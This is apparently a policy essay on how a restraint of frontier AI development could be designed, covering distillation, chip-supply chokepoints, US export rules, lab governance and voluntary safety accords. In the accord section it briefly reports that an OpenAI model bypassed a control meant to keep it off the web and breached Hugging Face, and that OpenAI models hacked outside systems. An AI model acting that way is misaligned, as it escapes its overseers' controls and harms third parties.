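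Distillation seems to help most, though the evidence is patchy. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a follower reach similar broad abilities with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But a distilled model can do well on tests and badly elsewhere, and followers probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own to get strong reasoning.

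Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project conclude that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. This is a good reason to doubt that China would continue at full speed. But when a leader stops, its existing models are still on sale and its existing secrets can still leak, and a follower can use both to reach the leader's level. The follower runs out of things to copy only once it has caught up, so the argument gives more reason to expect slow progress after that point than to expect catching up to take a long time.

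The leader could lengthen the delay by withholding its best model from customers, because followers can't distil a model they can't use. A gate on release would withhold it automatically. A halt to training would help followers more than a gate would, despite sounding stricter, if the company kept selling the models it already had.

A leader that holds back also gives up an advantage that might otherwise widen the gap. A leader can use its best models to speed up its own research, and it has the computing power to run more copies of them than a follower can. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought this effect was noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow. If a leader stops using AI this way and a follower starts, the follower could close the last part of the gap much faster than it closed the first part.

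### Cheaper training and new developers

A long restraint has to deal with developers who aren't on the list yet. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two:

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴

That is less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek used for R1, released in January 2025. By the end of 2028, a company with the computing power DeepSeek had in January 2025 could therefore train a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ models. If the leading developers had stopped in the meantime, that company would have reached the frontier.

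The sixfold figure is very uncertain. To separate better methods from bigger training runs, Ho and colleagues had to estimate how much ability a model gains from extra compute alone. They had enough data for only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the results ranged from no improvement in efficiency to a fiftyfold improvement each year. Training a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today could therefore still take 10²⁶ in two years, or only 4 × 10²². The list of developers would be about as long as it is now if the requirement stayed at 10²⁶, but could include many universities if it fell to 4 × 10²².

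How quickly training gets cheaper would also depend on what the restraint covers. Epoch AI notes that large companies such as OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important methods, including reasoning models. If a halt covered their research, training would probably get cheaper more slowly. If it covered only large training runs, the same researchers would have a strong reason to look for ways to do more with small ones.

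New developers have already appeared quickly. In November 2025, Nathan Lambert wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that most people who loosely followed AI could probably not have named a Chinese AI company at the start of that year. Some of the companies that later released highly rated models had started only after DeepSeek's success, and many needed only six months to roughly match the best open-weight models. Lambert expected Z.ai, the delivery company Meituan and Ant's Ling team to become better known in 2026. CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model that November and also found a growing number of Chinese companies at the open-weight frontier.

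Catching up with the open-weight frontier is easier than passing the closed one, because a newcomer can study and build on other companies' published models. The gap between the two frontiers may not close at all. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found Moonshot's model comparable to one that Anthropic had released in June, and concluded that the gap in cyber capabilities had broadly held since the summer. While the leaders keep advancing, newcomers gather behind them at a fairly steady distance. If only the leaders were restrained, the newcomers could all catch up, so a list of developers that was accurate on the first day might be badly out of date a year later.

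### The developers in the sample sentence

The last version of the sample sentence made companies wait nine months before using new models for AI research, but only if they spend more than $1 billion a year on computing for that research. This threshold may exclude some of the nearest followers. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Unless Anthropic spent more than $10 billion, Z.ai and MiniMax together spent less than $1 billion, so the delay would not apply to either of them.

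Missing these developers would matter because the rule's delay is longer than their lag behind the leader. On 3 December 2026, a company bound by the rule could use only models that had finished training by early March. If Moonshot were exempt, it could use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was as good as a model Anthropic had released in September. The leader would then do its research with AI about six months less advanced than Moonshot's, although it could run many more copies.

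This comparison also suggests a cut-off. A developer more than nine months behind has nothing better than the models the leaders may still use, so exempting it does little immediate harm. With names from the list, and a way to add others, the sentence becomes:

"Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, and any other company whose best model is less than nine months behind the frontier must not use an AI model to develop AI until nine months after that model's training ended."

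The evidence for including Meta and Alibaba is weaker than for the other companies, and a drafter should check both. "Behind the frontier" also needs a test, preferably one that measures the ability to do AI research, since general scores are a poor substitute. Such a measure may be hard to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Six of the ten named companies are American and four are Chinese, so neither country's legislature could make all ten comply by regulating its own companies.

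## Finding the suppliers and governments that could stop them

The ten companies in the sample sentence answer to two governments, and most of their computing power comes from chips made by one company in Taiwan. A chokepoint is a supplier or government whose refusal would prevent many developers from going ahead. AI has only a few chokepoints, so a campaign for restraint might achieve more by persuading those suppliers and governments than by pursuing each developer in turn.

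### From lithography machines to rented servers

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most complex machines used in making AI chips. They etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The most expensive part of a chip is its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC also essentially controls the packaging step that joins this memory to the processor, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

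Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips, and TSMC makes them. Large cloud companies buy most of the chips, put them in data centres and rent out part of the capacity.

| Stage | Main firms | Latest share | Government with the most direct power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | All EUV machines | Netherlands |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Nearly all AI chips | Taiwan |
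| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most HBM between them | South Korea; United States for Micron |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia over 66% of computing capacity in use, late 2025; Huawei about 6% of chips, 2025 | United States; China for Huawei |
| Data centres | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% of computing capacity, end of 2025 | United States, and the host country |
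| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, then Oracle and CoreWeave | The first three are almost certainly the largest | United States, and the host country |

The United States has power over suppliers in rows that do not name it. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can require a licence for chips that a foreign company makes with American technology, so it can restrict whom TSMC supplies. Several American allies also control exports of chipmaking equipment.

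Computing capacity is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five American companies in the data-centre row owned 63% of it in early 2024 and 71% by the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

China's share of AI computing power depends on the method of counting. Customs records suggest that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that they rent abroad.

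OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, mostly use chips owned by their parent companies. Outside suppliers could therefore stop OpenAI or Anthropic by refusing to rent them chips, but they could not stop Google this way.

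### How quickly a refusal would work

The start of the supply chain has the fewest companies, but their refusal would take the longest to affect a developer. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already has. If TSMC stopped making AI chips, developers could keep training on the chips already in data centres. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. A cloud company, by contrast, could switch off a customer's access the same day.

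A government that wanted to limit AI without disrupting the rest of the electronics industry would do better to control high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging than processors. Almost all high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging goes into AI. But the four big American chip designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment.

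None of these suppliers has much reason to act alone. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. A memory maker could refuse one developer and lose almost no money, but the computing power would go to a competitor. To slow AI as a whole, it would have to refuse every developer and lose its best business. For a cloud company, refusing a developer might also break competition law. Google, for example, both rents computing power to Anthropic and competes with it, so cutting Anthropic off could look like an attempt to remove a rival. A government order would remove most of these difficulties, since it could apply to every supplier at once.

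### The rule of 19 November 2026

The United States already uses this chokepoint against Chinese developers. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

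1. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
2. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law. The total includes data centres that operators have networked to work as one.
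3. The requirement applies worldwide, and also when an owner later changes how it uses the chips.
4. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement.

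An H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as the draft treaty assumes, a Chinese company could stay within the limit and match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in two months. It would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore allows small models and experiments but would make a frontier-sized training run at a single site impractical without a licence.

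The rule does much better on the five-blank form than any of the public appeals. It identifies who must act (exporters and data-centre operators), what they must do, the legal power behind the duty, the condition that triggers it and the penalty. Moonshot is one of the companies the rule is aimed at, but the duties fall on the data-centre operators it rents from rather than on Moonshot itself.

The rule may already be having an effect. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Moonshot needed another major release to pass the point where American developers had stopped, the longer gap could add several months to the three suggested by its current lag.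 But this forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access, while the rule allows for licences. A company that wants the rule softened also has a reason to describe the damage as severe.

The leading developers are also suppliers, as Z.ai's difficulties show. Its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release, partly because American companies have become better at preventing others from distilling their models. One person told The Business Times that the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai is trying to get more out of smaller models. It has released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like a model three or four times as large.

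The November rule is a tool for winning the AI race, and it would need a different aim to restrain AI. Asian data centres have begun approaching American clients to replace their Chinese ones. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November. The rule may not have caused the fall, but other customers can rent the chips that Moonshot can't. If an American frontier developer rents them, the rule speeds up that developer while slowing Moonshot.

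### Ways around a chokepoint

Smuggling is already common. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power and slightly more than xAI was using at the time. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* identifies one sign of smuggling in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

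These numbers also show how much the controls have achieved. If 660,000 is a third of the total, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, not much more than OpenAI alone. Controls can keep a developer from training at the frontier even if some chips are smuggled in. But the draft treaty's stricter limits, which would leave only small clusters unmonitored, would need far better enforcement.

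China can avoid American and Taiwanese suppliers altogether by using its own chips. By July 2026 these had passed half of the Chinese market, but Nvidia still dominated frontier training, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Memory is the largest obstacle for Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output of computing power.

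Huawei can still build large sites with weaker chips. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which forecasts 141,000 by early 2028. That is only 7% of the present capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest. But no foreign government could shut Horinger down by refusing a licence, so restraining it would need Beijing's consent.

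The chips that developers already have are harder to deal with than either smuggling or Huawei. With the equivalent of a million H100s, a company could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, and several American developers have about that many or more. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs search engines, advertising and other cloud services, and its owners could rent some of it to a developer that had lost its usual cloud provider.

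The 60 or so largest AI data centres, three of them in China, account for only about 27% of deployed capacity (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*), so inspecting them would not be enough. This is one reason why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart think the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, and that export controls help by reducing the number of governments that have to take part.

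They even suggest that an international agreement might not be necessary for a while. If strict chip controls and very strong protection against theft preserved the American lead, the US government could control frontier AI through domestic law. That was more plausible in November 2024 than it is now. The nearest Chinese developer is only about three months behind by Raschka's estimate, and anyone can download its best model.

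### Who can give the order in Washington

"The United States" is too vague for the first blank, because the president, the agencies and Congress have different powers.

The president can act fastest, mostly by using powers that Congress has already granted. The president can direct federal agencies through executive orders and, in a declared emergency, block many transactions with foreigners. A president's power to forbid an American company to train a model in Texas on its own chips is much less clear. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report their largest training runs, but he did not try to stop any. President Trump cancelled the order in January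 2025.

A president can also put pressure on developers through government purchases, but this gives little leverage over the largest ones. Recent military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, about 250 times that ceiling.

Among the agencies, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the clearest power over chips. It can change export rules without a vote in Congress, and often does. It tightened them in 2023, extended them to Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) again changed how officials review applications. A November rule tightened the controls on chips but formally removed the control on exporting AI model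 weights that the Biden administration had introduced in its last days.

The agency that issues a rule may not be the one that decided it. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. Anyone who wanted the rule extended to all frontier training would therefore need to persuade people outside BIS. Export law would also be an obstacle, because it governs what leaves the country or moves between foreign owners and gives BIS no general power over an American company that trains a model in the United States.

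Congress can create that power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which was law on 4 December 2026. All three would establish a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Kind of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | A power to block particular models |
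| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model | A gate on release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow | Pacing |

The SAFE AI draft is closest to the sample sentence, because a limit on the growth of capabilities could cover models that a company uses only for its own research. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. But most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until the middle of 2028. The draft has one Republican backer, and if Trump vetoed it, two-thirds of both chambers would have to vote to override him. Schiff's bill would restrict the release of models, so it might not cover internal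 use.

### Who can give the order in Beijing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the clearest legal power over Chinese AI companies. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public, and many of these companies must pass a security assessment before launch. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. But the measures exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so on paper the CAC can block a public release but has no equivalent power over training.

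The CAC can be harsh when the leadership supports it. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Other bodies could also put pressure on a developer. The National Development and Reform Commission approves large investment projects, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industry.

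Chinese officials also give companies instructions that are not based on any published law. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told domestic technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, and Nvidia has told investors that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. Companies that obeyed are now more exposed to the November rule, which restricts the foreign data centres where they use Nvidia's chips. If officials can tell a company which chips to use, they can probably also tell it to cancel a training run.

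None of these bodies could commit China to an agreement with the United States. The CAC also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission headed by Xi Jinping, and a decision to accept a weaker position in AI would almost certainly need his approval. In Grace's example, China offers to slow down if the United States does too, and Xi is the person who could make that offer. The State Council, China's cabinet, could then issue regulations to carry it out, and the CAC or a ministry could enforce them.

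### State or company

One might object to addressing a demand for restraint to the US government, since companies build the country's frontier models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) answers a similar objection, but by "restraint" it means a US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. Its reasons for focusing on the government apply only partly to limits on AI development.

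They argue that the government might buy strategically important AI from companies that remain independent, as the military awards suggest. It might also become more closely involved with those companies in future. Both possibilities are good reasons to ask a government how it will use AI, but neither gives it control over a training run today.

Their other reason is that other countries may assume the government and the companies are close, even if they have few links. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind was a London company owned by Google's parent. If Anthropic promised to slow down, Chinese officials would therefore want to hear from Washington as well, because the promise might do little to reassure them if the US government was still talking about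 winning.

The case for addressing companies is that they can act now. Anthropic's managers could cancel a training run today, whereas Congress would need months to pass a law and a regulator would need more time to apply it. A country's intentions can also change, either because its leaders change or because a leader wants something different once it becomes possible. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. American chip policy has reversed direction several times since 2023, so a rival would have good reason to doubt a promise that depended on an agency rule, which is easier to undo than a law.

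A company cannot stop its competitors, so the main duty belongs to the state. Companies still need duties of their own, to cover the period before a law takes effect and to give inspectors the access that a law would require. Voluntary pledges can serve some of these purposes if someone inside the company has the authority to keep them.

### The sample sentence with suppliers and governments

The previous version of the sample sentence gave ten companies the same duty but no authority to which they had to answer. It also had nothing in the last blank, for what follows if they don't comply. With governments and suppliers added, it becomes:

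The US Congress must forbid Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon from using an AI model to develop AI until nine months after that model's training ended. China's State Council must impose the same rule on Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Both must also apply it to any other company in their country whose best model is less than nine months behind the frontier. If a regulator finds that a company has broken the rule, cloud companies must stop renting AI chips to it and chip designers must stop selling to it.

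The threat in the last part would work well against Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent nearly all their computing power. It would be much weaker against Google, which designs its own chips and owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, because Google would have to cut off its own supply. The drafter could add TSMC to the list, but Google would keep the chips it already has, so the regulator would also need the power to enter its data centres and shut them down. In China, the rule would have to cover Huawei as a supplier, and only Beijing could enforce that. If Mistral, in France, came within nine months of the frontier, it would answer to neither the US nor the Chinese government.

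## Establishing who can commit a company

Congress and China's State Council may take years to impose such a rule, if they ever do. Until then, a developer will hold back only if people with authority over it decide it should. Someone judging a company's promise therefore needs to know whether the person who made it could order the company to hold back, and who could cancel that order.

### Tracing authority upwards

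Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, the board of directors manages a company or supervises the people who do. One way to find who can commit a developer is to start with a particular act, such as cancelling a training run, and work upwards:

1. Find who could order the act today. This is usually the chief executive.
2. Find who can dismiss that person. This is usually the board.
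3. Find who can replace the board. This may be the founders, a parent company or a trust.
4. Find who could make the decision too costly to keep. These may be investors, customers, suppliers or staff.

People in the fourth step can pressure a company but can't bind it. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept its restrictions and went to court. Even a controlling shareholder normally can't order directors to cancel a project. It has to elect directors who will.

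### Anthropic's trust and its founders

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two bodies that will share control after the sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A separate company owned by the seven co-founders will hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

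Public shareholders will have at most 49.9% of those votes, so they can't outvote the founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if the founders can't reach a majority, the special share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. If 70% of public votes favoured a proposal, 70% of the founders' votes would too, and the public would in effect decide. The special share disappears once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days.

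The founders don't need to own much of Anthropic to keep this power. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares. By Lichtenberg's figures, that is about 1.4% of the company, or about a tenth for all seven together. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company in total but still 50.1% of the votes.

Neither body can cancel a training run directly. The trust would have to persuade the directors it elects, or replace them. The founders could act more directly, because Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board.

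Vacancies can weaken the trust too. In early October, the blog post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed seven board seats, four of them for the trust to fill. One of the four was empty, so the trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors. Amodei, the chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie, so he would have decided the outcome if the trust's three directors had wanted to stop a training run and the other three had not. The public offering may change these rules, but the trust would still need to fill its seats to have a majority.

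The four current members of the five-seat trust are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; the security expert Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' new class of shares carries votes only on certain limited matters, so their influence depends heavily on what those matters are. According to loops, the trust agreement is not public.

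Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty would help protect directors who gave up profit by slowing down, but it doesn't require them to slow down. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how the directors strike that balance.

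Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares without ordinary votes, so they influence the company mainly as suppliers of computing. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. A board that halted training would have to find another use for that capacity, resell it or renegotiate. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will carry out the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. The sample sentence would restrict that work, so although Anthropic's leaders have the power to adopt it, they apparently don't intend to do so alone.

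### Control of OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

| Developer | Chief executive | Who can replace the chief executive | Who controls that body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Anthropic's board | The trust, for a majority of seats; the founders for the rest |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | OpenAI's board | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | The board of Alphabet, its parent | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes in 2025 |
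| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's board | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes in 2025 |
| xAI | Elon Musk | The board of SpaceX, its parent | Musk, who has long held most of SpaceX's votes |

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, but the foundation alone appoints the directors. The foundation's safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can stop the company from releasing a model. OpenAI agreed to this with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, so it would be harder to undo than an ordinary company policy. A call for conditions on releasing models could well be addressed to a committee like this, but the committee is less suitable for the sample sentence, which concerns models that a company uses internally.

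A committee can also act only on the information it receives. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

OpenAI is also the clearest case of a board that had the authority to act but could not make its decision last. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Directors who tried to cancel a training run could face the same revolt, although this dispute was not about one.

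Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI can each make a decision alone and keep it in place. They can also withdraw a commitment as easily as they give it. Musk, for example, launched xAI soon after signing the pause letter. Anthropic would be slower to commit, but if Amodei changed his mind, a promise could survive with the support of the trust's directors.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new name for AI. Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed for their companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed instead of Altman, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Amazon, one of the ten companies in the sample sentence, did not sign.

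The text is about a page long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep models from hacking other systems.
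2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

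Deutscher notes that leading developers already had much of the first layer of controls before they signed. An OpenAI model had nevertheless bypassed a control meant to keep it off the web and then breached another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore have formally met the first commitment and still had the breach. The third layer, outside auditing, is the more valuable addition because an auditor might have found the weakness earlier.

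On the five-blank form, the accord does well on who acts and fairly well on what they do:

| Blank | White House Accord, September 2026 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Six named companies, including a committee of each board | 16 named companies, later 20 |
| What they do | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Publish a safety framework; don't build or release a model whose risks they can't keep below their own limits |
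| By what power | Not stated, but each company controls its own operations | Not stated, but each company controls its own operations |
| On what condition | No date at signing | Framework due by the next summit, in February 2025 |
| What follows if they do not | Nothing, apart from a mention of possible laws | Nothing |

The four layers do not require a company to halt, pace or withhold anything. An auditor could report that a model was evading its controls, and the company could go on training it while staff looked for a fix. But the fourth layer creates a body that could help enforce a later restraint. If directors gave their committee the power to suspend training, the accord would make fixing the problem a condition of continuing.

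The commitments may be slightly more enforceable than "morally binding" suggests. US law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has often pursued companies that broke their published privacy promises. It could try the same against a signatory that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor. But the commission would have to be willing to bring the case under a president who, Basu reports, praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

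The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Zuckerberg was closer to Amodei, calling it a start that "the whole industry could come to" in IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). Agreement across the whole industry probably required weak terms, since the signatories included both Amodei, who wants to slow down, and Huang, who sells the chips.

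Trump said on the day that he was considering a ten-person safety committee and would soon name an "AI czar". More useful deadlines came about ten weeks later, when the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Outsiders will be able to check whether each company has an auditor by New Year, but it will be harder to check how independent the auditors are, because the companies hire them.

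### How companies kept the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an earlier set of promises, give some idea of what to expect. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included seven of the ten companies in the sample sentence: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon and Z.ai, then called Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. On paper, these commitments go further than the White House Accord because they include a duty to stop.

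Companies mostly kept the part of their commitments that outsiders could check, though not all on time. About a dozen had published frameworks by early 2025. xAI had only a draft by the February deadline and finished it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its commitments.

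The duty to stop depended on thresholds that each company set and could change. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision under which it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to stop training more capable models when its safety measures weren't ready, arguing that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody. The people who could commit these companies in 2024 could also release them from those commitments later without any outside body's consent.

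This record suggests that the six signatories of the accord will probably appoint auditors on time or soon after. It gives much less reason to expect any of them to stop a profitable project because an auditor objects. A company that promises to stop in that case could make the promise harder to drop by putting it in a contract with the auditor, or by requiring a group like Anthropic's trustees to approve any change.

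### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

In the United States, it could be a crime for all AI developers to sign an agreement to stop together, even though that is the obvious solution if none wants to stop alone. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, including those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, without considering any benefits. A company can face a fine of up to $100 million and an executive up to ten years in prison. Customers who lose money can sue for three times their loss.

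A court might treat a joint slowdown less harshly than a price cartel. It could apply the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. But greater safety may not count as one of those benefits. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable, and said such arguments should be made to Congress.

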